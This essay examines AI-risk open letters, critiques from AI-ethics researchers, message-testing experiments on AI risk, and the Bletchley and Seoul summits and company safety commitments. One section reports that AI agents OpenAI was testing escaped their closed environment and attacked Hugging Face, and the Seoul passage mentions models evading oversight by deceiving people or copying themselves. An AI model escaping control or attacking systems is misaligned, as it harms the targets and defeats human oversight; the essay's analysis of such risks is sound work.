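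The CAIS sentence also did not require the executives to change their public position. The pause letter had cited interviews in which Altman and Hassabis urged caution. It had also quoted an OpenAI statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and added, "That point is now." OpenAI could agree with the CAIS sentence without saying when such review should begin.

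AI companies may also have had something to gain from the warning. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. The suspicion is reasonable, but it can't explain why pandemic researchers and climate scientists signed, and an executive may profit from saying something he believes. ABC's *Tech world warns of risk of extinction from AI* reports that CAIS convinced the industry figures to come forward, which makes it less likely that the companies devised the warning themselves.

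In 2025, acknowledging the danger still didn't mean accepting limits on development. Soon after the superintelligence statement, OpenAI called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and wrote that "obviously" nobody should deploy them without being able to control them. It left open whether the whole field should slow down. This position limits only deployment, and it doesn't specify who judges whether a system is under control. The statement's signatories wanted to stop development itself and to give that judgement to scientists and the public.

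The signatories did not say how a prohibition would work, and critics attacked them for it. The blogger thezvi records the argument in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, held that any real version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because it would need a global body with the power to stop everyone. He also could not see how existing research would continue under it. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to regulate.

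Tegmark has a point about how norms begin, since campaigners usually start with a principle. But a ban also has to define what it prohibits, and the published definitions of superintelligence differed. FLI's announcement described it as outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the statement's preamble used "essentially all". A system that outperformed all humans at most cognitive tasks, but not essentially all, would be banned only under the first definition.

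### The objection from AI ethics researchers

The first work cited in the pause letter's notes is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They compared a language model to a parrot because the model strings words together from statistical patterns without understanding them. All four rejected the letter in a reply published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023).

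Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell agreed with parts of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, such as its support for watermarking synthetic media. But they thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted readers from the ways companies were already exploiting workers, taking data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power. They also thought it made the companies look good by exaggerating what their systems could do, and placed responsibility on the machine instead of its builders. They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and model designs and holding them accountable for what their products put out. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken,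 and workers traumatised by filtering AI output.

Their charge that the letter addressed none of these ongoing harms is slightly overstated, since it included calls for watermarking and liability, but it did leave out the workers and the data. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered that present and future dangers "are not mutually exclusive", and pointed to the institute's support for the EU's AI Act. Two months later, the CAIS sentence did not mention present harms, though CAIS called addressing them crucial in its press release.

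The objection combines three claims: that talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms, diverts lawmakers and funders, and gives authority to the companies and researchers who warn of it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and only the one about the public has been tested directly by experiment.

### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Participants were assigned to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about catastrophic risks from AI. A second read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits,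 and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ in content more than in tone.

Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The catastrophe headlines raised belief that AI was capable of causing catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. On a ten-point scale in Study 3, the rise was 0.31, which was not significant after correcting for multiple tests.

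If the distraction claim is right, the same headlines should lower ratings of immediate harms. The table shows the effects Hoes and Gilardi report. The adjusted p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
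|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are in the opposite direction to what the distraction claim predicts, although only one of those six is statistically significant. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, narrowly missed statistical significance. Study 3 did not replicate it, and its unadjusted p-value suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with its result. However, Study 3 had no British participants, so it can't show whether the fall in Study 2 was specific to them.

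In every group of Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and thought the immediate harms were more likely. These results are good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. The effects in the table also come from separate ratings, which don't make anyone choose between harms, whereas the critics worry about competition for limited attention. Hoes and Gilardi asked some ranking questions in the first two studies, but used the ratings to test the distraction claim. Other experiments have tested whether such messages move anyone to act.

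### Policy and money

Lawmakers' time and foundations' budgets are limited in a way that survey participants' concern is not. Hoes and Gilardi did not study either constraint, so *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

The available evidence doesn't show that the statements simply diverted attention from present harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order, the main American policy to follow the first two statements, dealt with present harms as well as frontier models. A House of Lords committee, quoted in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, which suggests that at least some legislators were not diverted.

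The Ford Foundation granted DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after the first two statements. It also gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which works on bias, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Two recipients are too few to show how the statements affected funding, and nobody knows what these two would have received without them. Still, neither group suffered the immediate collapse in funding that critics may have expected.

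*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one version of the distraction argument, which holds that talk of extinction creates hype, hype attracts investment, and investment crowds out work on present harms. The paper proposes a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction. It also questions whether more investment would necessarily take attention from present harms. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who once made the distraction argument, has withdrawn it for both policy and public opinion. He thinks the two camps have often helped each other in policy fights, despite their unwillingness to work together.

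A subtler version of the claim is consistent with this evidence. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, accepts that the executive order covered both kinds of harm but argues that treating them as safety issues narrows the remedies. Safety in this sense includes audits and reporting rules but not challenges to workplace surveillance or mass data collection. He compares this framing with President Truman's "right to safety and security", which officials meant as protection for Black Americans from white mobs. On the reading he follows, it led to more modern police forces and did little to end state violence. Chen offers an analogy rather than a measurement, but counting bills and grants would not refute his argument, because it concerns what the bills contain.

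### Authority

The claim about authority is the hardest to test. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quoted Mitchell as saying that the pause letter asserted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI", and noted that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor. Musk had signed the letter, and he announced his own AI company that July. Chen takes up a suggestion that "AI safety" is less a concept than a well-funded, well-connected community that increasingly sets the terms of debate.

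The signature lists give this some support. CAIS put chief executives and prize-winning scientists at the top of its announcement, and the people DAIR had named, such as content moderators and gig workers, did not appear as a group. Governments did take up the question of extinction. *Big bang, low bar* notes that it reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

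This doesn't show that the statements gave anyone power. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind ran the companies whose products governments were trying to understand, and ministers would probably have met them anyway. The statements more plausibly helped people and groups without a product, such as Bengio and the nonprofits, though that too is a guess.

By 2025 FLI's demand had moved some way towards its critics' position. It required public buy-in, which gives ordinary people a veto that neither earlier text offered, and FLI published a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was safe and controllable. But the veto covers only superintelligence, so a gig worker managed by today's software gains nothing from it.

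### What the statements achieved

The statements won attention, some of it hostile. FLI reported that UNESCO had used the pause letter to press governments on its own ethics principles. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,370 technologists and academics signed a reply in July 2023 saying that AI was "not an existential threat to humanity". thezvi, who signed the two later texts, thinks opponents have used the pause letter ever since to mock anyone who mentions the danger, as if every such person wanted an immediate pause.

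The one-sentence CAIS statement lasted better. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament in September 2023, and Hoes and Gilardi cite it as a prominent expression of the existential-risk view. It gave officials a respectable statement to repeat. However, it doesn't say what a developer must do, so nobody can be shown to have violated it.

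The two texts that made demands failed to win the developers' agreement. TIME reported that the pause letter had not achieved its goal, and Fortune (2025) reported that Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were pursuing the technology that the third statement would prohibit. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 laboratory employees asked the American government in July 2026 to help build the tools for a slowdown. That September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers were still urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field.

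## Experiments on which messages about AI move people to act

Hoes and Gilardi measured what people believed after reading headlines about AI. Campaigners also need people to act, for example by signing a petition, writing to a representative or changing their vote. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested which messages might lead people to do so. Messages about extinction came last in both studies that ranked them by willingness to act, but a different message came first in each, and only one of the two recorded what participants actually did.

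### Choosing between messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public and that campaigners should start with harms closer to home. But they think the existential risk is real and want laws that reduce it. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI. One works for Blue State, a campaign agency, and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Their paper names no funder.

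The researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025, and weighted the answers by age, gender, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and respondents chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

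Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It forces people to choose between messages. If they rated each message from one to five instead, many would give nearly everything a four.

Respondents saw 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 messages in all, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,540 times. One simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divide the result by the number of times it appeared. The figures in this example are invented.

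| Message | Times shown | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,540 | 1,400 | 500 | +0.25 |
| B | 3,540 | 885 | 885 | 0 |
| C | 3,540 | 500 | 1,400 | −0.25 |

Every question produces one best and one worst choice, so the 18 scores average about zero regardless of what respondents think of the messages. MaxDiff can therefore rank the messages, but it cannot measure how many people any of them would move to act. Some messages would score above zero and others below it even if all 18 would send every respondent to a town hall meeting, or if none would send anyone.

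A message's score also depends on the other messages in the test. Suppose all respondents rank the 18 messages in the same order. In random sets of four that include it, the ninth message will be the best about 12 per cent of the time and the worst about 8 per cent, so it scores 0.04. If the researchers drop the eight messages above it, it will be the best every time it appears and score 1, even though nobody has changed their mind about it. Respondents are also only predicting what they would do, and many people who say a message would make them write to a representative never write.

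Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about weapons of mass destruction fell in the middle. Respondents picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst more often than as best, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk as the lowest theme across all demographics, but in their own breakdown it ranks fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

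Each theme had only three messages, so a single message could change its average considerably. The mental health theme averaged below zero, but it would have averaged zero without the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Existential risk may also be a stronger theme than its three messages suggest.

Focus groups also raised a doubt about the winning message. Participants cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely saw it as a political matter, and often felt that it was up to them to retrain. The three messages about children's safety did not have this problem. They scored more consistently than those on any other theme, and participants kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers who killed themselves after using chatbots.

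### A trial with a real petition

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, published a trial with 3,467 British adults. It preregistered the trial, recording its plans before collecting the data. The Lab randomly assigned participants to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act.

The Lab combined the results in an index, on which environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab set the strongest harm at 100 and scaled the others to it. If so, the 14 is relative to the top score and is not the percentage of people who would act. If the index reflects how much each text raised willingness to act, scores of 100 and 14 could come from increases of 10 points and 1.4 points, or of 1 point and 0.14. As with MaxDiff, the order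 of the scores is more informative than the numbers.

By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence than people's predictions of their own behaviour, though it takes only a few seconds when the petition is already on the screen. The figure pools all participants, so it cannot show which harm led people to sign.

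Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that were happening now, and on harms to others, especially those they felt responsible for. The link with anger is a correlation, because the Lab assigned the texts but couldn't control people's emotions, and those already inclined to act may get angry more easily. Still, it suggests one reason why messages about extinction did badly. Anger usually requires someone to blame, and warnings like the 2023 CAIS statement don't identify anyone responsible.

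Social Change Lab is funded by grants, including some from the Climate Emergency Fund, and its founder used to work with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. Readers may wonder whether these ties contributed to environmental harm coming first. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to skew the analysis towards a cause they favour, but they could still describe one harm more vividly than another.

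### Messages about bias

Campaigners who use the rights frame usually face an audience that trusts AI to be neutral. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) offers advocates and experts advice on this problem, based on three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. It lists no funder. Test groups read a short message about AI for at least 30 seconds before answering questions, and most of the messages were about bias. A control group answered the questions without reading a message.

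One message said that AI "echoes" the biases of society. Compared with the control group, it raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.75 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. A version that added that AI echoes the interests of people in power raised agreement by 6.5 per cent. A message comparing AI to an amplifier lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by about 4 per cent.

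These are modest changes in belief after a single reading. The surveys also asked about policies and voting, but the figures the institute published to support its advice cover only people's understanding of AI. The data are old, too. The institute dates the surveys to between July 2022 and March 2023, although it also says they followed focus groups held in August 2023.

None of the surveys tested a message about extinction, but the subject came up in interviews and focus groups. Some participants began by saying that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. They seemed reassured after reading that AI finds patterns in data and is not conscious. The FrameWorks Institute counts this as a success because people with "existential fears pushed to the background" can concentrate on what they can control.

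This reverses the distraction argument, since a message meant to help people think about immediate harms seems to have reduced their concern about catastrophe. The evidence is thin and comes mostly from conversations with a few dozen people. Still, it suggests a practical problem for a coalition that includes both camps. One partner's recommended opening line may undercut the other's case, and for a poor reason, since a system can be dangerous without being conscious.

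### What a real incident changed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The American research firm Engagious was partway through testing messages on conservative and liberal men and women at the time. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not give the number of participants or name a funder.

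The first script, in late July, said that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. The danger had seemed like conjecture in July but now seemed real, an effect Engagious describes as "sizable".

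The two rounds were not a controlled comparison, because they took place weeks apart and Engagious had changed other parts of the script. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe of themselves, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped, and the first may have had nothing to do with catastrophe. Turning a dial also doesn't show that a participant would act.

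The result is still interesting because the attack, unlike earlier warnings about advanced AI, had an identified victim, a company, and tied the harm to a particular developer. Benford and Snow would call this empirical credibility. The attack also persuaded conservatives, whom the chief executives' statements had not.

Engagious recommends a script that starts with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to the Hugging Face attack, and then turns to catastrophe and proposals for regulation. Participants in the first round supported all six proposals, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government was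 competent to enforce them.

### Why the rankings differ

A British survey sharpens the disagreement between the rankings. For *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies on their communications, commissioned polls of 2,004 British adults, 102 members of Parliament and 502 technology professionals in early 2026. It asked the public which of six arguments against AI described the most important drawback. It asked MPs which of the same six would be most persuasive to MPs.

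| Study | Place and date | What it asked | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | US, October 2025 | Which message would make you act | Jobs | Existential risk |
| Social Change Lab | UK, published March 2026 | Willingness to act after reading | Environmental harm | Extinction |
| Teneo, public | UK, early 2026 | Most important drawback | Unpredictable harms (24%) | Electricity and other resources (6%) |
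| Teneo, MPs | UK, early 2026 | Most persuasive argument to MPs | Fraud and abuse (31%) | Surveillance and bias (5%) |

Environmental harm came first in one British study and last in another at about the same time, so the country and date can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the studies measured different things. Someone may think runaway AI is the greatest danger but have no idea what to do about it, whereas a plan for a nearby data centre gives people a public meeting to attend and a petition to sign. Wording probably matters too, since Teneo's argument was about electricity use setting back progress on climate change, itself a rather remote concern.

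The studies also tested different messages. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental message, and Teneo did not test extinction by name. Teneo's argument about unpredictable harms was that AI is developing faster than regulation and may do "large-scale or irreversible harm in ways we cannot predict". People who fear a banking crash and people who fear extinction could both choose that argument, so it was a vague risk message that beat jobs in Teneo's study. The explicit extinction message finished last elsewhere.

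The difference over jobs may come partly from the countries studied. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that inflation and the cost of living made job losses a bigger concern for Americans, and note that Europeans, who generally have stronger labour protections, are more positive about AI at work. But the simplest reason why messages about jobs did only moderately well in Britain may be the one their focus groups gave, that people worry about work but don't see it as a cause to campaign for.

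The timing of a study also affects its results. Social Change Lab's participants expressed much more anger about child safety in their writing while the press was covering a scandal over the chatbot Grok, which had been undressing people in photographs. Both rankings that put extinction last predate the Hugging Face attack.

### Explaining the weak response to extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues draw on psychological theories to offer three reasons why messages about extinction fail. They call their use of these theories "inferential" because they have no direct experimental evidence that the mechanisms apply to AI. Their own results and the other studies allow a rough test of each reason.

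The paper's first explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of mortality makes people defensive, so they dismiss the message and cling to what they already believe. If so, other messages about death should fail too, but those about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, and the paper's main example of a story that engaged the public is a teenager's suicide. Many Labs 4, a large replication project, also failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic findings.

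The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months will be eight times as large after a year and 512 times as large after three, and hardly anyone guesses the second figure. A person who expects steady progress will find a forecast of runaway AI absurd. This bias is well established, and it may well make people think the danger is far off. But mass unemployment from AI depends on much the same growth in AI capabilities, so the bias may not explain why jobs came first.

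The third, that people engage best with things they can relate to their own lives, fits the results better, since nobody has lived through an AI takeover. But Americans over 65, most of them retired, were among the most responsive to the messages about jobs and children, and people without children ranked the children theme second. Both groups seem to have been thinking of other people, which is consistent with Social Change Lab's finding about concern for others.

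*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is also a difficult case for the theory because it engaged the American public with an unprecedented catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that Hiroshima and the bombing of European cities were still within living memory. This is reasonable, but few of the film's American viewers had ever been in a bombed city. If other people's memories can count as a personal reference point, the theory will be hard to refute.

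A simpler explanation is that most people do not believe AI will cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to name, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years. Only 9 per cent mentioned AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change and 42 per cent for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Believing in a deadly threat need not stop people from acting, since many climate campaigners presumably think climate change could kill a great many people.

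The response to the Hugging Face attack suggests that people in Engagious's groups had trouble believing in the danger rather than relating it to themselves. The attack had no effect on their lives, so it should have made little difference if personal relevance was the problem. It did help, as a real case should if people had doubted the danger. This is one uncontrolled comparison and cannot settle the matter. The availability heuristic, a habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, would also explain the change. Trippenbach and colleagues had cited the heuristic as a reason to talk about present harms. Since July 2026 it may also be a reason to talk about AI systems that escape control.

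Disbelief probably isn't the whole explanation, since Benford's disarmament activists were convinced of the danger and still came to feel powerless.

### Persuading legislators

Campaigners who lead with extinction often reply that they are not trying to move the general public. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, took the extinction argument directly to British parliamentarians, and a team of three persuaded more than a hundred of them, from several parties, to back its campaign publicly. The statement they supported refers to the 2023 warning about extinction and says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It also describes specialised AI as beneficial to science and medicine, and calls for the government to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

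This is good evidence that legislators will add their names to a statement about extinction, which some campaigners had doubted. It does not show that arguments about extinction are more persuasive to them than arguments about jobs or child safety would be, because nobody gave a comparable group a different argument. Those who supported the statement may have cared mostly about the part on national security. The meetings may also have mattered more than the framing, since a legislator in a meeting can raise objections and hear replies, whereas respondents in a message test see a sentence or two.

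Teneo's poll gives ControlAI some support. In it, 29 per cent of the MPs polled thought the argument about unpredictable and possibly irreversible harm would be the most persuasive to their colleagues, just behind fraud and abuse and well ahead of jobs, at 17 per cent. But they were guessing about other MPs, and the argument did not mention extinction.

At least one experiment has tested messages about AI on legislators. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators, randomly varying the content. Stories about AI drew about as much engagement as expert information did. This suggests that legislators, like the public, respond to human stories and not only to analysis. However, engagement meant actions such as clicking on a link, which take far less commitment than voting for a bill.

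ControlAI's supporters have not yet got their law either, because Britain's promised AI bill has stalled. A hundred sympathetic parliamentarians can keep raising the subject, but the government controls most of Parliament's time for debating bills.

### Whether public opinion is the right target

Campaigners need more than public agreement, which they already have. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities of Americans across the political spectrum think the government has done too little about AI. Engagious's participants backed all six proposals before anyone had convinced them that a catastrophe was plausible, which is what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement.

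Agreement of this kind has little political effect by itself. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared policy outcomes on nearly 1,800 American questions with what different groups wanted, and found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that whether the public has a say depends on an issue's salience, meaning how important people think it is compared with other issues. When salience is low, officials and organised interests settle the matter between themselves. AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries.

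Salience is hard to raise with warnings alone. Google searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when CAIS published its statement and hardly changed around the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when Adam Raine's death was in the news. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that search data are a crude measure, but attendance at protests suggests the same. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest so far, in London in February 2026.

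They therefore recommend mobilising people over everyday harms and using the pressure to get laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. An outcry over chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers, and regulators could later apply the same measures to more dangerous systems. They admit that it could just as well lead only to age limits.

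The second outcome seems at least as likely, because a movement tends to seek remedies only for the problem it has identified. Parents who blame a company for what its chatbot said to their child have good reason to demand a test of how chatbots talk to children. That test would not show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and the parents have no particular reason to ask for one that would. Someone would have to add the wider test to the bill in committees and ministries, where developers have far more people than campaigners do.

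Developers in Britain would be easier to deal with if they knew what the public wanted. Teneo found that only about one in six British technology professionals correctly picked unpredictable harms as the public's leading concern; more of them guessed jobs. Fewer than 2 per cent could identify more than half of the arguments that the public or MPs found most compelling, and senior staff did worse than junior ones. A company that thinks people are worried mainly about their jobs will try to win them over with retraining schemes, and may not realise that a safety rule would also be popular.

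Developers also have a few persuasive messages. Teneo ran a randomised test of arguments for AI, and only one shifted British opinion. It was that AI would improve public services, with shorter waiting times in the National Health Service, and it raised support for AI from 45 to 56 per cent. Engagious's participants did not believe a script that promised miraculous gains in health, food production and the economy. A modest promise with a visible beneficiary seems to work better than a vast one, and campaigners on the other side have found much the same when describing harms.

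## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 the British government invited other governments, AI companies and researchers to Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Wang uses "safety" as an example of a boundary object, and governments and companies that agreed on little else did at first come together around the term. But only the first summit had "safety" in its official name.

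| Summit | Official name | Who signed the main text | Notable refusals | What the text promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU | None | Shared evidence on frontier risks, and national policies to match |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 10 countries and the EU (leaders), 27 and the EU (ministers) | China | Cooperation between safety institutes, and proposals for risk thresholds |
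| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries | United States, United Kingdom | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 88 countries and international organisations | No leading AI power | Inclusive, human-centred development of AI |

### How Bletchley got both the United States and China

China and the United States both signed at Bletchley, two weeks after Washington had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) made this possible by describing risk so broadly that every government could find its own concern in it. One paragraph covers human rights, fairness, bias and privacy. The next covers the most capable models and warns of deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".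 It also mentions "serious, even catastrophic, harm", so people who use the risk frame could now cite a text that both powers had signed.

Each government also kept the right to decide what this meant at home. The declaration lets countries classify risks "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and repeats the phrase in relation to their policies.

The Bletchley Declaration leaves out military AI, export controls and democracy, any of which might have kept a government from signing. It prohibits no system, sets no limit on acceptable risk, and creates no monitoring body, so no one could prove a violation. It says that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encourages them to be open about their plans.

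*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, still describes China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration as beneficial because it gave the signatories a common language for discussing shared interests. The gain was modest, since the United States and China did not agree on a standing AI dialogue of their own until September 2026.

The summit's more tangible results were two new public AI safety institutes, one announced by Britain and the other by the United States. The British institute would test advanced models and do research, and the American one would turn existing voluntary guidance into detailed methods for testing AI and reducing its risks. Leading developers also agreed to let the British institute test new models before release. CSIS counted seven such developers, while Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) counted four and cited a Politico report that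 three of the four had still not given the institute this access by late April 2024.

Civil society had a small part at Bletchley. A minister told the UK Parliament that the government had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders beforehand. But more than a hundred organisations, including the Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter that called the summit a missed opportunity and said it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Many such groups doubted that technical means alone could make AI safe.

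### What companies promised in Seoul

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit, which had three themes of safety, innovation and inclusivity. China attended in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), but signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement. Its reasons are unclear. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both texts. In their declaration, the leaders promised to promote "democratic values", which the Bletchley declaration had not mentioned, but the ministers' statement doesn't contain that phrase and China didn't sign it either. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China did not rule out taking part in future, and China signed the next summit's text in Paris.

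The ministers were more specific than the Bletchley signatories had been. They named two risks: that a model could help people outside government make chemical or biological weapons, and that a model could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

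Sixteen companies signed a separate text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Magic and Nvidia from the United States and 01.AI and MiniMax from China joined later.

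AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework would set out the thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable, how the company would keep risks below them, and what it would do if it could not. "In the extreme", the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to assess risks before releasing a model, assign staff and money to the work, and report publicly on how they were carrying it out.

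This goes much further than Bletchley because it names the companies, the task and the deadline. But each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. A company may also change its approach, as long as it publicly explains why.

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes supporters who read the same commitments differently. Beth Barnes, who runs a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, welcomed them as an agreement to set red lines. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, was encouraged that the industry was focusing on disinformation, data security and bias. Nick Clegg of Meta used his statement to promote the company's openly available models. Several research and policy groups are also quoted in support,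 but no trade union or human rights organisation is. Under the commitments, companies need only explain "how, if at all" they involve outsiders in assessing risk.

### Whether they kept the promises

The commitments created no body to check compliance, so nonprofits checked it themselves. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, published a tracker soon after the deadline and found that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the tracker's totals as six companies that complied fully, four that complied in part and six that fell short.

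More frameworks appeared during 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the nonprofit that Barnes runs, shows that twelve of the twenty eventual signatories had published one. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts those two as failures too, and notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. But five of the eight failures were not Chinese companies, and *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reports that seventeen Chinese developers had made similar voluntary commitments at home.

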